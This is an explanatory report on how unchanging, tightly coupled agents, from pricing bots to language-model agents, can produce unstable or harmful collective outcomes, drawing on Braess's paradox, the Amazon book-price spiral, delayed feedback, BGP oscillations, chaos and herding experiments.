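# Unpredictable collective behaviour among autonomous agents that do not change, and the case for governing it in advance

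## What does it mean for agents to be static and tightly coupled?

Software agents are programs that act on their surroundings without a person approving each step. They set prices, trade shares, write code and answer customers, often alongside other agents in places such as markets, power grids and code repositories. Together they can overload a network or crash a market even when each one works as its makers intended and none has changed since deployment. Some people take this as a reason for anticipatory governance, which means building the capacity to foresee, test for and limit harms before anyone knows which of them will occur. Judging that case requires being clear about what stays the same in such agents and what links them.

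The basic pattern can occur without computers. *The Problem of Algorithmic Collisions* (Chiodo and Müller, 2025) recounts a dinner party at which the host kept bringing one guest more food. In the host's culture it is rude to leave a guest's plate empty, and in the guest's it is rude to leave food on the plate. The guest kept eating and the host kept serving until one of the two authors worked out what was happening and explained each person's custom to the other. Nobody had made a mistake or changed their manners during the evening, and neither the host nor the guest wanted the result.

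In this report, an agent is any system that repeatedly observes its surroundings and acts on them without a person approving each step. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026), in *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a report for the Australian government, describe how a language model (a neural network trained to produce text) becomes an agent when added software lets it plan, act, observe the outcome and repeat. They find similar loops in chess engines, self-driving cars and rule-based automation. Foster (2026), in *Agency as a New Organizing Abstraction for Computer Science*, uses a much narrower definition, under which an agent must have a goal, a memory, an interface to its environment and a "policy generator", a component that works out courses of action while the system runs. A program that repairs a computer cluster by a procedure fixed in advance does not qualify. The narrow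 definition suits Foster's purpose, which is to isolate what is new in computer science, but this report needs the wider one because very simple programs can cause the same problems as sophisticated ones.

Agents affect one another through shared infrastructure, which Reid and colleagues call the substrate. This is anything that many agents use and affect at once, such as a market, a network or a job queue. Two agents that never exchange a message are still linked if they write to the same files or buy in the same market, because one agent's action becomes the other's input.

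An action is locally rational when it is sensible for the agent's own goal, given what that agent can observe. Foster, borrowing from Herbert Simon's work on bounded rationality, judges decisions similarly, by the information, time and resources the agent had when making them. The host's decision to keep serving clearly meets this standard, because the host did not know the guest's customs and would have stopped if they had. That kind of ignorance is easy to fix at a dinner party. Chiodo and Müller worry about settings where it is hard to fix, because developers often cannot find out which other systems are operating where theirs will run.

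Emergent behaviour is the hardest of these terms to define. Darius, Hoppe and Aleksandrov (2025), in *Systemic Risks of Interacting AI*, use it for behaviour of a whole system that arises through interaction and that nobody can deduce or explain from the behaviour of the single components. This leaves unclear whether the components are considered separately or together. At the dinner, neither custom alone implies an endless meal, but anyone who knows both can deduce one in a few seconds. A more usable definition is a pattern in the whole population that no agent shows when tested alone. Chiodo and Müller reserve "emergent" for cases like a flock of starlings moving as one, and call the dinner a "collision". But they describe emergent phenomena as ones that no single participant reflects, and the dinner fits that description too.

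### What can change while the rule does not

Another example from Chiodo and Müller helps explain the word "static". Suppose an electricity company controls its customers' car chargers and appliances, and switches them on at the hour of the night when demand is lowest. Three things could change here: the rule (start when demand is lowest), the state the rule acts on (such as tonight's demand and the number of cars plugged in), and the set of agents present, which grows when a second company adopts the same scheme.

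State changes all the time, and it should, since a rule that ignored its inputs would be useless. Changes in the set of agents are easier to overlook. When one company uses the scheme, consumption moves into a quiet hour. If every company adopts it, with no change to the code, and they all calculate the same quiet hour, a vast number of devices start together and create the surge the scheme was meant to avoid.

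Adding agents makes this worse because the number of possible pairs grows faster than the number of agents. Among *n* agents there are *n*(*n* − 1)/2 possible pairs, so 50 agents make 1,225 pairs and 100 agents make 4,950. Chiodo and Müller note that halving the number of systems cuts the interactions to about a quarter. Most pairs in a real system may never interact, so the formula gives an upper limit on the number of interacting pairs and is little guide to how many are dangerous.

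"Static" means only that an agent's rule is fixed, so the term covers quite different machines. In a neural network, the rule is the weights, which are numbers set during training that determine how the network turns inputs into outputs.

| Kind of agent | What stays fixed | What changes as it runs | Static? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed formula | The formula | Current inputs | Yes |
| Fixed formula with memory | The formula | Inputs and stored values | Yes |
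| Language model with fixed weights and a growing context | The weights | Inputs, messages, tool results, notes | Yes |
| System still in training | The learning procedure | Inputs, memory and the weights themselves | No |

In 2011, two booksellers on Amazon each set the price of a biology book by multiplying the other's price by a constant, and the book was eventually listed for more than $23 million. This is a famous example of the simplest kind of static agent, which responds only to its current input. A trading program that sells whenever the price drops below its average over the past hour is one level more complex, because its response to the current price also depends on earlier prices.

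Most current interest is in the third rung. Foster notes that a language model is a fixed function while it is in use. Its context, the text it is given at each step, grows. Reid and colleagues point out that an operator can run many instances of one agent, each with its own context and behaving as a distinct entity. Experiments are needed to determine how far a growing memory can alter what such an agent does, but the weights remain fixed regardless.

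Foster ranks systems on a different scale, by how much of their behaviour the designers settle in advance. The scale runs from a fixed procedure through a parameterised policy and a planner to an open-ended policy generator. A language-model agent is at the far end, even though its weights are frozen. A tester can inspect a fixed procedure's mapping from situation to response before deployment, but a policy generator has no particular plan to inspect until it receives a goal and a situation, so the tester has to examine the generator itself. A static model is therefore the same function as it was yesterday, but testers may never have seen what that function does in today's situation.

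Whether agents count as static also depends on the timescale. A system whose makers retrain it every month is static for the purposes of a failure that lasts half an hour. Over a year, hardly any population of agents is static, because owners retrain models and rewrite rules. *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations* (Dulac, Marais and Leveson, 2011) rightly criticises traditional accident models for treating systems as static when all systems change over time.

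### Tight coupling and "normal" accidents

The dinner ended well partly because it was slow enough for a bystander to notice, form a theory and speak up between one helping and the next. Agents are tightly coupled when there is no such delay, and one agent's action reaches the others before anyone can correct it.

The idea of tight coupling comes from the study of industrial accidents. In *Accidents, Normal*, an encyclopedia entry on the theory he developed after the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania, the sociologist Charles Perrow sorts systems by their interactive complexity and their coupling. In a complex system, parts sit close together and share connections, feedback loops are common, and operators have only indirect information about what is happening, so small failures can combine in ways nobody planned for. The opposite is a linear system such as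 an assembly line, where a breakdown in the middle has no strange effects near the end. In a tightly coupled system, delays are impossible, the order of steps is fixed, there is only one way to reach the goal, and spare supplies and people are scarce.

Complexity and coupling vary separately. A dam is tightly coupled but linear, so when part of it fails, people understand what has happened but can't contain it. A university is complex but loosely coupled, so a dean can retract a bad decision and somebody can stand in for an absent teacher. A nuclear plant is both complex and tightly coupled. At Three Mile Island four things failed, three of which had failed before, and the operators could easily have handled any one of them alone. Together the failures produced readings that were correct but misleading. The operators followed their training, which made matters worse, and over half the core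 melted.

Perrow saw no clean way to run such a plant. Fast, invariable processes call for central control, while puzzling interactions call for discretion among the people closest to them, and it is hard to have both. He called the resulting accidents "normal" because they follow from the system's design, not because they are frequent. They may be very rare, but no amount of care will eliminate them. *Getting to Catastrophe* (Perrow, 2012) describes a normal accident as one in which everyone tries hard to be safe, but two or more failures interact unexpectedly because of complexity, then cascade because of coupling, each failure making the next more likely. Perrow applied this test strictly, excluding Bhopal, Chernobyl and Fukushima because managers had neglected safety in each case.

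When the year 2000 arrived, many computers failed because they mishandled dates, but the failures stayed isolated. Perrow conceded that the world was less tightly coupled than many had thought, and that the theory fits single, hard-wired systems best. Whether a population of agents on shared infrastructure resembles one hard-wired plant or several loosely connected ones must be established case by case. Perrow did, however, name global financial markets as a possible recent addition to the list of risky systems.

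The main reply came from researchers who studied organisations that run dangerous technology and seldom have accidents. In *The Self-Designing High-Reliability Organization*, first published in 1987, Rochlin, La Porte and Roberts (1998) granted that the idea of normal accidents seemed well grounded in experience and theory. They and their colleagues studied aircraft carriers, air traffic control and similar operations, and credited their good safety records to technical expertise, stable processes, a high priority on safety and a habit of learning from trouble. If such operations are complex and tightly coupled but still safe, accidents are not inevitable.

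*Moving Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations* (Leveson, Dulac and colleagues, 2009) argues that neither Perrow nor the reliability researchers defined coupling carefully. It argues that air traffic control is safe because its designers deliberately made it loosely coupled. The designers divided the sky into sectors, limited the handoffs between them and kept aircraft far enough apart for controllers to correct their mistakes. That removes the reliability researchers' best counterexample. But Perrow's chart roughly reverses the accident records, placing nuclear weapons and aircraft in the dangerous corner and mining and most manufacturing in safer ones. Perrow had also conceded that some placements might reflect a rough idea of how often each kind of system has accidents, which would make the argument circular.

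This criticism of the chart is hard to answer. It rejects the claim that accidents are inevitable but keeps the two dimensions, whose discovery Leveson and colleagues call an important contribution. Engineers choose how tightly to couple a system, usually trading slack for efficiency, so a market or job queue for agents will be about as tightly coupled as its builders make it. The argument is harder to apply when nobody designs the whole system. Leveson's engineer starts from a blank slate and controls the whole design, whereas Reid and colleagues describe agents meeting on the open internet, where no central authority governs them and nobody may have decided how tightly they are coupled.

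Perrow's accidents begin with something breaking, but Dulac and colleagues point out that accidents can also happen when nothing breaks, which matters even more for agents. As the Mars Polar Lander descended, its legs unfolded and generated spurious signals. The software engineers had been told that such signals meant touchdown, so the onboard software shut off the engines and the spacecraft crashed. The legs and software had both performed correctly, but the designers had not accounted for the interaction between them.

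### The claim under examination

The claim is this: adaptation by the components is not necessary for harmful or unpredictable collective behaviour.

"Adaptation" means a change in the rule or the weights, as on the top rung of the ladder. The claim is only that adaptation is "not necessary", so one clean case is enough to establish it. The dinner party is arguably one, if an uncomfortable guest counts as harm. The claim does not cover how often static agents do damage, or imply that learning is safe. It uses "or" because harm and unpredictability (which itself has several senses) can occur separately. For example, anybody who knew both customs could have forecast the endless meal. To refute the claim, a critic would have to show that in every apparent example some agent's rule changed along the way, perhaps because an engineer edited it.

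Reid and colleagues argue that testing an agent and freezing its weights is not enough for a company to know how the agent will behave once deployed among others, because failures can emerge from interaction even when each agent behaves as designed.

The best-known survey of the subject puts its weight elsewhere. Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, list "destabilising dynamics" among seven risk factors and describe it as a matter of systems that adapt in response to one another. Their mathematics does allow for the other case. With non-adaptive agents, they write, the variables are the agents' actions and the state of the environment, while strategies and network weights stay fixed. With adaptive agents the strategies become variables too, and a learning algorithm governs them. (They also use "static" in a different sense, for the game theorist's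 habit of studying equilibria instead of change over time.)

After drawing this distinction, they focus mostly on adaptive agents, with good reason, because learning adds problems of its own. A standard learning method that is guaranteed, under modest conditions, to settle on the best policy when one agent uses it alone can cycle between policies when several agents use it together. They acknowledge that a single non-adaptive agent can get stuck in a loop, then say that multiple, adaptive agents create more opportunities for instability. Neither statement covers multiple agents that do not adapt. Yet their main historical example, the stock market "flash crash" of May 2010, seems to be such a case. They describe trading algorithms caught in a feedback loop, and add that similar crashes can occur when agents with similar strategies react to the same signal. Neither mechanism requires the algorithms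 to learn during the crash.

The disagreement is mostly about emphasis and partly about words, since an agent that changes tactics in response to events may count as adapting in everyday speech even though its weights do not change. The wording could still matter in practice, because Hammond and colleagues propose regulating adaptive multi-agent systems as one direction for dealing with destabilising dynamics. A law that used "adaptive" to mean "still learning" would not cover agents on the first three rungs of the ladder, and every language-model agent with frozen weights is on the third.

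## How can sensible choices by each agent harm all of them?

When no agent's rule changes, any collective harm must come from how the rules interact. A population that has settled on a bad outcome needs a different remedy from one that can't settle, so it helps to distinguish bad outcomes from unstable ones. A population is in equilibrium when no agent could do better by changing only its own choice. An equilibrium is stable if the agents' ordinary reactions return them to it after a small disturbance. Neither definition requires the outcome to be good for anyone.

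### A free road that makes everyone late

In 1968 the German mathematician Dietrich Braess discovered that adding a road to a network can lengthen every journey. In the usual example, 4,000 drivers travel from Start to End through either town A or town B. The road from Start to A is narrow and takes *T*/100 minutes when *T* drivers use it. The road from A to End is wide and always takes 45 minutes. The route through B has the same two kinds of road in the opposite order. The drivers split evenly, and each journey takes 2,000/100 + 45 = 65 minutes.

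Now somebody builds a link from A to B that takes no time to cross. A driver who goes Start–A–B–End uses both narrow roads and avoids both wide ones. The first driver to try this gets home in about 40 minutes. Others follow, until all 4,000 drivers are using both narrow roads. Each journey then takes 40 + 0 + 40 = 80 minutes, 15 more than before the link opened.

A driver who goes back to an old route saves no time. Heidelberg University's *Braess's Paradox as a Routing Problem* follows a single driver who returns to the route through A and spends 40 minutes on the crowded road to A and then 45 on the wide road, 85 in all. The old route through B also takes 85 minutes. The shortcut is quicker whatever the other drivers choose, because a narrow road takes 40 minutes even when it carries all 4,000 drivers, while a wide road takes 45. All the drivers would gain from an agreement to ignore the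 shortcut, but each could then save time by breaking it.

So the outcome is bad but stable. A few drivers who try another route lose five minutes and switch back. More generally, we can expect this kind of traffic to settle. For any such network, we can calculate a number that falls whenever one driver switches to a quicker route. It falls by exactly the minutes that driver saves. There are only finitely many ways to distribute the drivers among the routes, so the number cannot fall forever and the switching has to stop. The proof assumes that drivers switch one at a time.

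Language-model agents can also make choices that leave them all worse off. Goodyear, Guo and Johari (2025), in *The Effect of State Representation on LLM Agent Behavior*, had 18 agents running on GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, choose routes in a small version of this network for 40 rounds. At equilibrium, a journey uses up 300 points without the link and 360 with it. They kept the model fixed and varied only how the prompt described earlier rounds. When each agent got a summary of its own past choices and how much better it could have done, an average of 17.7 of the 18 agents took the link. When each agent got a full transcript with raw payoffs and everybody's choices, only 4.7 took it. Human players in an earlier laboratory version averaged 14.8.

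Agents working from summaries came closer to the equilibrium than agents working from transcripts, and generally earned less in the network with the link. They were better at pursuing their own interest, and in this network doing so lowers everyone's earnings. More capable agents would presumably take the link even more reliably, so capability alone does not protect against a stable bad outcome. To prevent that outcome, somebody has to close the link, charge agents for using it or get them to make a binding agreement.

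### The $23.7 million book about flies

The two booksellers' price spiral came to light in April 2011, when a researcher in the biologist Michael Eisen's laboratory looked on Amazon for *The Making of a Fly*, which was out of print. The cheapest of fifteen used copies was listed at $35.54, and the cheaper of two new copies at $1,730,045.91. Eisen watched the page until he saw the pattern, which he describes in *Amazon's $23,698,655.93 book about flies* (2011). Once a day, a seller called profnath set its price at 0.9983 times that of a rival called bordeebook. Some hours later, bordeebook reset its price to 1.270589 times profnath's new one.

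Both rules make commercial sense. Profnath presumably had a copy and wanted to be the cheapest seller by a small margin. Eisen guesses that bordeebook did not have the book. It had many good reviews, so it could list a copy at a higher price, wait for a buyer who trusted it, then buy profnath's copy to fill the order and keep the markup.

Each full cycle multiplied the price by 0.9983 × 1.270589 ≈ 1.268. (Chiodo and Müller's account has 0.9963 as the first factor, but Eisen's post has 0.9983, and The Scholarly Kitchen's *Algorithmic Pricing on Amazon* (2011) likewise reported 99.83%.) Growth of 27% a day doubles a price roughly every three days. Starting from $100, the book costs about $1,080 after 10 cycles, $11,600 after 20 and $1.35 million after 40. The number of cycles needed to reach the peak price is

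ln(23,698,656 / 100) / ln(1.2684) ≈ 52,

or a little over seven weeks. Nobody seems to know what price the spiral really started from, so the 52 days are an illustration.

The outcome depends on whether the product of the two factors is above or below 1. If both sellers had undercut each other by 0.17%, the product would have been about 0.9966, and the price would have fallen by a third of one per cent a day. That is an ordinary price war, and a minimum price in either program would have stopped it harmlessly. With a product above 1, no positive price satisfies both rules, so the population has no equilibrium to return to. Neither seller could have discovered this by inspecting its own rule, because multiplying a competitor's price by 1.270589 is reasonable when that price is anchored to something other than the seller's own price.

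The prices in this case were unstable but predictable, and Eisen could forecast each seller's next price to five significant digits. The price rises ended when somebody at profnath evidently noticed them. On 19 April profnath's price dropped to $106.23, and bordeebook's soon followed to $134.97, which is 1.27059 times as much, so bordeebook's rule was apparently still running. The harm was small, because the two shops only priced themselves out of a sale, but selling that prompted more selling was also part of the stock market's flash crash of May 2010.

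### Correcting too much, too late

The booksellers' rules amplified every price rise. Rules for sharing a server or a road usually do the opposite and reduce the load when it gets too high. They can still fail if they react too strongly to outdated information.

Suppose several agents send work to one server. Let *e*(*t*) be the excess load at step *t*, meaning the amount above the level the server handles best (or below it, if the number is negative). Every agent follows the same cautious rule, which is to remove 30% of the excess it sees, or add work if there is room to spare. Together, *n* agents correct a share *k* = 0.3*n* of the excess. If they all see the current load, then

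*e*(*t*+1) = (1 − *k*) · *e*(*t*).

The excess shrinks towards zero as long as *k* is below 2. Six agents (*k* = 1.8) overshoot at every step but still settle, while adding a seventh would make the swings grow.

Now let the load report be one step old. The agents correct what was there a moment ago, so

*e*(*t*+1) = *e*(*t*) − *k* · *e*(*t*−1),

and the limit on *k* drops from 2 to 1. Three agents settle and four do not. The table starts with a sudden excess of 100 units.

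| Step | 3 agents, current report | 4 agents, current report | 3 agents, old report | 4 agents, old report |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 1 | 10 | −20 | 100 | 100 |
| 2 | 1 | 4 | 10 | −20 |
| 3 | 0 | −1 | −80 | −140 |
| 4 | 0 | 0 | −89 | −116 |
| 5 | 0 | 0 | −17 | 52 |
| 6 | 0 | 0 | 63 | 191 |
| 7 | 0 | 0 | 78 | 129 |
| 8 | 0 | 0 | 22 | −101 |
| 9 | 0 | 0 | −49 | −255 |

The trouble in the last column begins at step 2. By then the four agents have already pushed the load 20 units below the ideal level, but their report still shows the excess of 100 from step 1, so they remove another 120.

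To see where the limit comes from, try a solution of the form *e*(*t*) = *r*^*t*. Substituting it gives *r*² − *r* + *k* = 0. The two roots of this equation multiply to *k*, and once *k* is above ¼ they are complex numbers of equal size, so each has size √*k*. With three agents the swings therefore shrink by a factor of √0.9 ≈ 0.95 per step, and with four they grow by √1.2 ≈ 1.10. (A real server cannot have less than no work, so real swings stop growing at some point and carry on at that size.)

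Matsunaga's *The asymptotic stability of x_{n+1}-x_{n}+Ax_{n-k}=0* quotes the general condition, which Levin and May and later Kuruklis proved. If the information is *d* steps old, the population is stable only when *k* is above zero and below 2cos(*d*π/(2*d*+1)). This upper limit is 2 for current information and 1 for one step of delay. At two steps it is about 0.62, so the population is stable with at most two of these agents. At five steps it is about 0.28, and even a single agent overcorrects.

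With one step of delay, though, a single agent removes the excess smoothly. A tester who ran it alone would record an excess of 100, 100, 70, 40, 19, 7 and 1, and would have good reason to approve it. The growing swings come from the four agents together, so they are emergent behaviour in the sense this report uses. If each agent knew it was one of four, it could correct 20% instead of 30%, which would bring *k* down to 0.8, but an agent can't tell from the load report how many others are reading it.

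Delay helped at the dinner party, where the pauses fell between actions, but it is a hazard on the server, where the agents act at every step on out-of-date reports. If all four acted only at every second step, the report would include their last correction by the time they acted again. The first equation would then apply, and the excess would go from 100 to −20 to 4, so slow agents would do better than fast ones following the same rule.

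Supply chains have the same structure, with goods in transit in place of old information. In *Reliability and Effectiveness of Autonomous AI Agents in Supply Chain Management*, Long, Simchi-Levi and colleagues (2026) gave language models the four roles in the Beer Game, a classroom simulation in which a retailer, wholesaler, distributor and factory each decide every week how much to order. Only the retailer sees what customers buy, and shipments typically take two weeks. Human players often forget the beer they have ordered but not yet received, so they order it again. Even when customer demand was identical in every run, the models' orders varied more between runs the further a role was from the customer, and for a given role this variation could grow as the weeks passed.

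Some of that spread comes from the models' own randomness, which my four-agent server does not have, so the match with the equations is loose. Despite the delay, Long and colleagues' agents cut average costs by up to 80% compared with teams of students in their best configuration, which combined a well-chosen model, shared data, tuned prompts and limits on orders. But an occasional run can still be disastrous when the average cost is low, and a company that experiences one run at a time will care about both.

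### When everyone switches at once

The proof that Braess's drivers settle into a stable pattern assumes that they switch routes one at a time. Commuters who all choose at the same time each morning can fail to settle, even with only two identical roads to choose from.

Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari (2026), in *Warned alike, AI agents avoid the less-crowded road while people take it*, tested this with 50 agents running on one small GPT model. Each of the two roads takes 20 minutes plus 80 times the share of agents using it, so an even split gives everybody 60 minutes. In the relevant condition, the agents received no traffic report and saw only their own road and travel time for the past five days. In one typical run, a random first split of 21 to 29 became 29 to 21. All 29 agents on the slower road then switched and 19 of the other 21 stayed, which left 2 agents on one road and 48 on the other.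 From then on, nearly all the agents switched roads together. Across ten runs, about 99% of agents switched every day, and the average journey took 96 minutes, compared with just under 61 if they had chosen by coin toss.

Leaving a road that was slow yesterday is sensible if yesterday is all you know. In the server equation, the first road went from 4 agents above an even split to 23 below it, so 1 − *k* was about −23/4 and *k* was nearly 7, well above the limit of 2. The swings could not grow much after that because there were only 50 agents to move. Ezaki and colleagues' prompts asked the agents to consider how others might react, which may have encouraged some of the switching. All the agents also shared a model, which raises the separate question of overload from correlated choices.

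Goodyear and colleagues saw something similar in their network before the link opened. When GPT-4o agents worked from full transcripts, the emptier of the two routes carried only about 15% of them on average, compared with about 40% when they worked from summaries. The experimenters read the agents' reasoning and found that those with transcripts often reacted only to the round just finished. They describe this as anecdotal, but the arithmetic gives reason to expect it.

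Here the equilibrium is excellent and the population just never reaches it, which is Braess's problem turned round. Chotibut, Falniowski and colleagues (2019), in *The route to chaos in routing games*, proved that this can happen however gently people react. In their model a very large number of users choose between two roads whose cost is proportional to traffic. Each user keeps a probability of taking the first road, and after every round shifts it towards the cheaper one by a fixed formula with a fixed step size. (Only the stored probability changes, so these users are static agents with a memory.)

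Close to equilibrium, their formula reduces to the server equation with current information. The combined correction is *k* = *a* · *b*(1 − *b*), where *b* is the share of users on the first road at equilibrium and *a* is proportional to the total traffic. The limit is again *k* = 2, so if users split evenly at equilibrium, the system settles only while *a* is below 8. Every such network therefore has a hidden capacity, a level of traffic above which it no longer settles. Halving the step size roughly doubles this capacity but does not remove it. Above the capacity, a crowd with an even equilibrium split alternates between the roads, and its average travel time approaches twice the optimum as traffic grows. If the equilibrium split is uneven, enough traffic makes the system chaotic.

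An operator who watched only long-run averages would miss all of this, because the average flow on each road over time is exactly the equilibrium flow, as Chotibut and colleagues also proved. Each road carries half the traffic on average, even though on any given day nearly everyone is stuck in a jam on one road.

### Internet routes that never settle

All these cases except the booksellers' have an equilibrium to aim for. Internet routing can lack one, and this can cause trouble even when no agent overcorrects or acts on outdated information.

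The internet consists of tens of thousands of separately run networks, which use the Border Gateway Protocol (BGP) to share which destinations they can reach. BGP lets each operator rank paths by its own policy, for instance to favour a cheaper partner. If every network took the shortest path instead, they would all be working on the same well-understood problem. Griffin, Shepherd and Wilfong point out in *The Stable Paths Problem and Interdomain Routing* (2002) that operators set their policies with little or no global coordination.

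Varadhan, Govindan and Estrin (2000), in *Persistent Route Oscillations in Inter-Domain Routing*, showed that some combinations of policies make such networks oscillate between routes forever, even in very simple layouts. Engineers had widely believed that the networks would always settle on a set of routes. Griffin and Wilfong, in *An Analysis of BGP Convergence Properties*, considered what to do about independently defined policies that never converge when combined.

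The standard small example, which teaching slides from the University of Washington call the "bad gadget", has three networks around one destination. Each has a direct path to the destination but prefers to go through a neighbour: network 1 through 2, network 2 through 3, and network 3 through 1. The preferred path exists only while that neighbour is using its own direct path, and longer detours are not allowed.

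Start with network 1 going through 2, and the other two going direct.

1. Network 2 sees that 3 is going direct, so it switches to the path through 3. That destroys network 1's path through 2, and 1 goes back to its direct path.
2. Network 3 sees that 1 is now direct and switches to the path through 1. That destroys network 2's path, and 2 goes back to direct.
3. Network 1 sees that 2 is direct and switches to the path through 2. Network 3 loses its path and goes back to direct, which is where the three of them started.

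Changing the order of moves can't give the three networks a stable arrangement. In a stable arrangement, any network using its indirect path must have a neighbour that is going direct, and any network going direct must have a neighbour that is not. The two kinds of network would have to alternate around the ring, which is impossible because three is odd. Two networks that each prefer to go through the other can alternate, so they have two stable arrangements, and which one they reach can depend on who moves first.

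Engineers have had to deal with this problem in practice. A technical memo from the Internet Society (2002) describes two types of persistent oscillation that arise in certain configurations of features meant to help BGP cope with large networks, and gives design guidelines for avoiding them. In the three-network ring, the oscillation would stop for good if network 3 settled for its direct path, because 2 would then go through 3 and 1 would go direct. But operators usually keep their policies private, and a network that sees only its neighbours' announcements cannot easily tell that it is part of a ring.

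## Why is the outcome hard to predict when every agent is known?

If every operator published its routing policies and every developer published its agents' weights, some populations would be easy to predict, as the two booksellers' prices were, but others would stay hard to predict for any of three reasons. Small errors in measuring the starting state can grow until the forecast is worthless. Chance events near the beginning can settle the outcome. And the only way to learn what some rules produce is to run them. Better measurement helps with the first problem, closer attention to early events with the second, and more computing power with the third, but each does little for the other two.

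### Small errors that keep doubling

Take a number *x* between 0 and 1, replace it with 4*x*(1 − *x*), and repeat. This is a version of the logistic map, a simple model of an animal population in which *x* is the population as a share of its maximum. The rule never changes and involves no chance. The table shows the results for two starting values that differ by one millionth.

| Step | Starting from 0.3 | Starting from 0.300001 | Difference |
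|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.300000 | 0.300001 | 0.000001 |
| 5 | 0.08795 | 0.08793 | 0.00002 |
| 10 | 0.04342 | 0.04297 | 0.00045 |
| 15 | 0.1770 | 0.1505 | 0.026 |
| 20 | 0.9418 | 0.0331 | 0.91 |

*On a generalization of the logistic map* explains that, for almost every starting value, small errors double on average at each step (a growth rate of ln 2). After twenty steps, an error has grown by a factor of 2²⁰, or about a million, so an error of one millionth of the range becomes as large as the range itself. Measuring the starting value a thousand times more precisely extends the prediction by only ten steps.

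A forecaster does not even have to run this rule step by step. *Spectral theoretic characterisation of Markov chain convergence* (2024) gives a formula that jumps straight to step *n*:

*x*ₙ = sin²(2ⁿ · arcsin √*x*₀).

The formula is exact, but it multiplies any error in the starting angle by 2ⁿ. Someone who knows the starting point to only six digits therefore can't predict far ahead, even if they know the rule perfectly and can compute it instantly.

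Populations of agents have many more variables than this, but some behave similarly. For example, the behaviour of Chotibut and colleagues' drivers can become chaotic in heavy traffic. The evidence for language models is experimental. In *Collective AI can amplify tiny perturbations into divergent decisions*, Shimao, Khern-am-nuai and Kim (2026) ran committees of five agents, all using the small open model Qwen2.5-7B, that discussed a policy question for 20 rounds and then chose one of three options. They removed all randomness by always taking the model's top-ranked next token (a word or piece of a word), and exact reruns gave identical results. They then wrote 20 versions of each question that differed only in wording or formatting. On nearly all of the 12 questions, committees that had read different versions diverged over the rounds, and they often reached different decisions.

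Some of this sensitivity comes from the model, since a single agent's answer can also depend on wording. But when the agents judged once, without discussion, the final decision was usually less sensitive, so discussion tends to amplify existing differences.

The amplification is slower than in the logistic map. Shimao and colleagues also reran committees of commercial models on identical prompts, with the randomness setting at zero. On one health question, the gap between runs grew at rates of 0.02 to 0.09 per round, depending on the committee's design, compared with 0.69 per step for the map. At 0.09, a gap takes seven or eight rounds to double. They do not claim to have proved mathematical chaos, and they found that letting agents see fewer of the earlier arguments slowed the divergence.

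In a follow-up experiment, *Low-Margin Branch Points in Deterministic LLM Deliberation*, Shimao and Khern-am-nuai (2026) traced how a tiny difference enters a discussion by slightly altering the model's internal numbers while it wrote one token. The text changed within the next ten tokens in 604 of 5,120 trials where the two leading candidates for that token were nearly tied, and in none of 2,560 trials where one candidate was well ahead. Every later speaker then reads the changed text. They followed 15 altered discussions to the end, and 3 ended in a different decision. They had selected these 15 because the text had changed, so the result doesn't show how often this happens in ordinary use.

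### Early choices that stick

In a path-dependent process, early events matter much more than later ones, whereas in a chaotic system a small disturbance at any moment can redirect everything that follows. In the Music Lab experiment, which Salganik, Dodds and Watts published in 2006, people browsed and downloaded unfamiliar songs in separate online markets. When they could see how often others had downloaded each song, small early leads attracted more downloads, and the same song's success varied from one market to another.

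In *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades*, Hashemi, Ji and colleagues (2026) repeated this experiment with 168,480 language-model agents. They generated 48 new songs, so that none could be in any model's training data. Each agent received a persona with an age, a gender, a country and favourite genres. It read the 48 titles, chose four, read their lyrics and decided whether to recommend each one. Every recommendation added one to that song's count before the next agent's turn.

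The experimenters tested 13 models and built 17 separate "worlds" for each:

- One independent world of 1,440 agents, who saw no counts. Its results measure each song's appeal to that model.
- Eight weak-influence worlds of 720 agents, who saw the counts beside titles in random order.
- Eight strong-influence worlds of 720 agents, who saw the counts and a list with the most recommended songs at the top.

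Every world started with all counts at zero, and each agent acted once. The weights stayed fixed, and only the counts accumulated. Following the counts is sensible for a single agent, because other agents' recommendations carry some information about the songs.

The unpredictability measure *U* compares worlds that had identical rules. If *p*ⱼ(*i*) is song *i*'s share of all recommendations in world *j*, then *U* is the absolute difference |*p*ⱼ(*i*) − *p*ₖ(*i*)| between two worlds, averaged over all 28 pairs of the eight worlds and then over the 48 songs. If every world produced the same chart, *U* would be zero. Values of *U* are small because the average song's share is only 1/48. Multiplying *U* by 24 gives the fraction of recommendations that would have to move to other songs to turn one world's chart into another's. Averaged over the 13 models, *U* was 0.0239 under strong influence,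 so about 57% of recommendations would have to move. For two equally large groups of independent agents, *U* was 0.0028, or about 7%.

The other main measure, Kullback–Leibler divergence, compares each influenced world with the independent one. It is the sum, over all songs, of

*p*(influenced) × log [*p*(influenced) / *p*(independent)].

The divergence is zero when the two charts match. If two songs split the recommendations evenly in the independent world and 90 to 10 under influence, it is 0.9 ln 1.8 + 0.1 ln 0.2 ≈ 0.37. Divergence can be high even when *U* is zero. If all eight worlds promoted the same mediocre song, the agents would misjudge its appeal, but they would do so in the same way in every world.

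Both measures rose under influence for every model. Hashemi and colleagues applied the same formulas to the original Music Lab data and found that the models' average divergence was about nine times the human figure under weak influence and four times under strong influence. Under strong influence, GPT-5 diverged about as much as people did, while the small model Gemma 3 4B diverged more than eight times as much. All 13 models were less predictable than people under weak influence, but GPT-5, Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.6 were slightly more predictable than people under strong influence.

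The experimenters also compared how well a song's appeal in the independent world and its share among the first 30 agents predicted its final popularity. The table gives correlations, where 1 is a perfect match. "Reasoning" models work through a problem in text before they answer.

| Population | Appeal, weak influence | First 30, weak influence | Appeal, strong influence | First 30, strong influence |
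|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 0.74 | 0.32 | 0.56 | 0.72 |
| Reasoning models (average) | 0.74 | 0.88 | 0.69 | 0.88 |
| Other models (average) | 0.49 | 0.87 | 0.34 | 0.93 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.31 | 0.79 | 0.12 | 0.998 |

In the Gemma worlds with sorted lists, the first 30 agents, about 4% of a world, determined the chart almost completely, and the songs' own appeal hardly mattered. A forecaster could not have named the winning songs before the start, but could have named them with fair confidence after watching those 30 agents. Path dependence differs from chaos in this respect, because watching the first 30 steps of the logistic map gives no such advantage.

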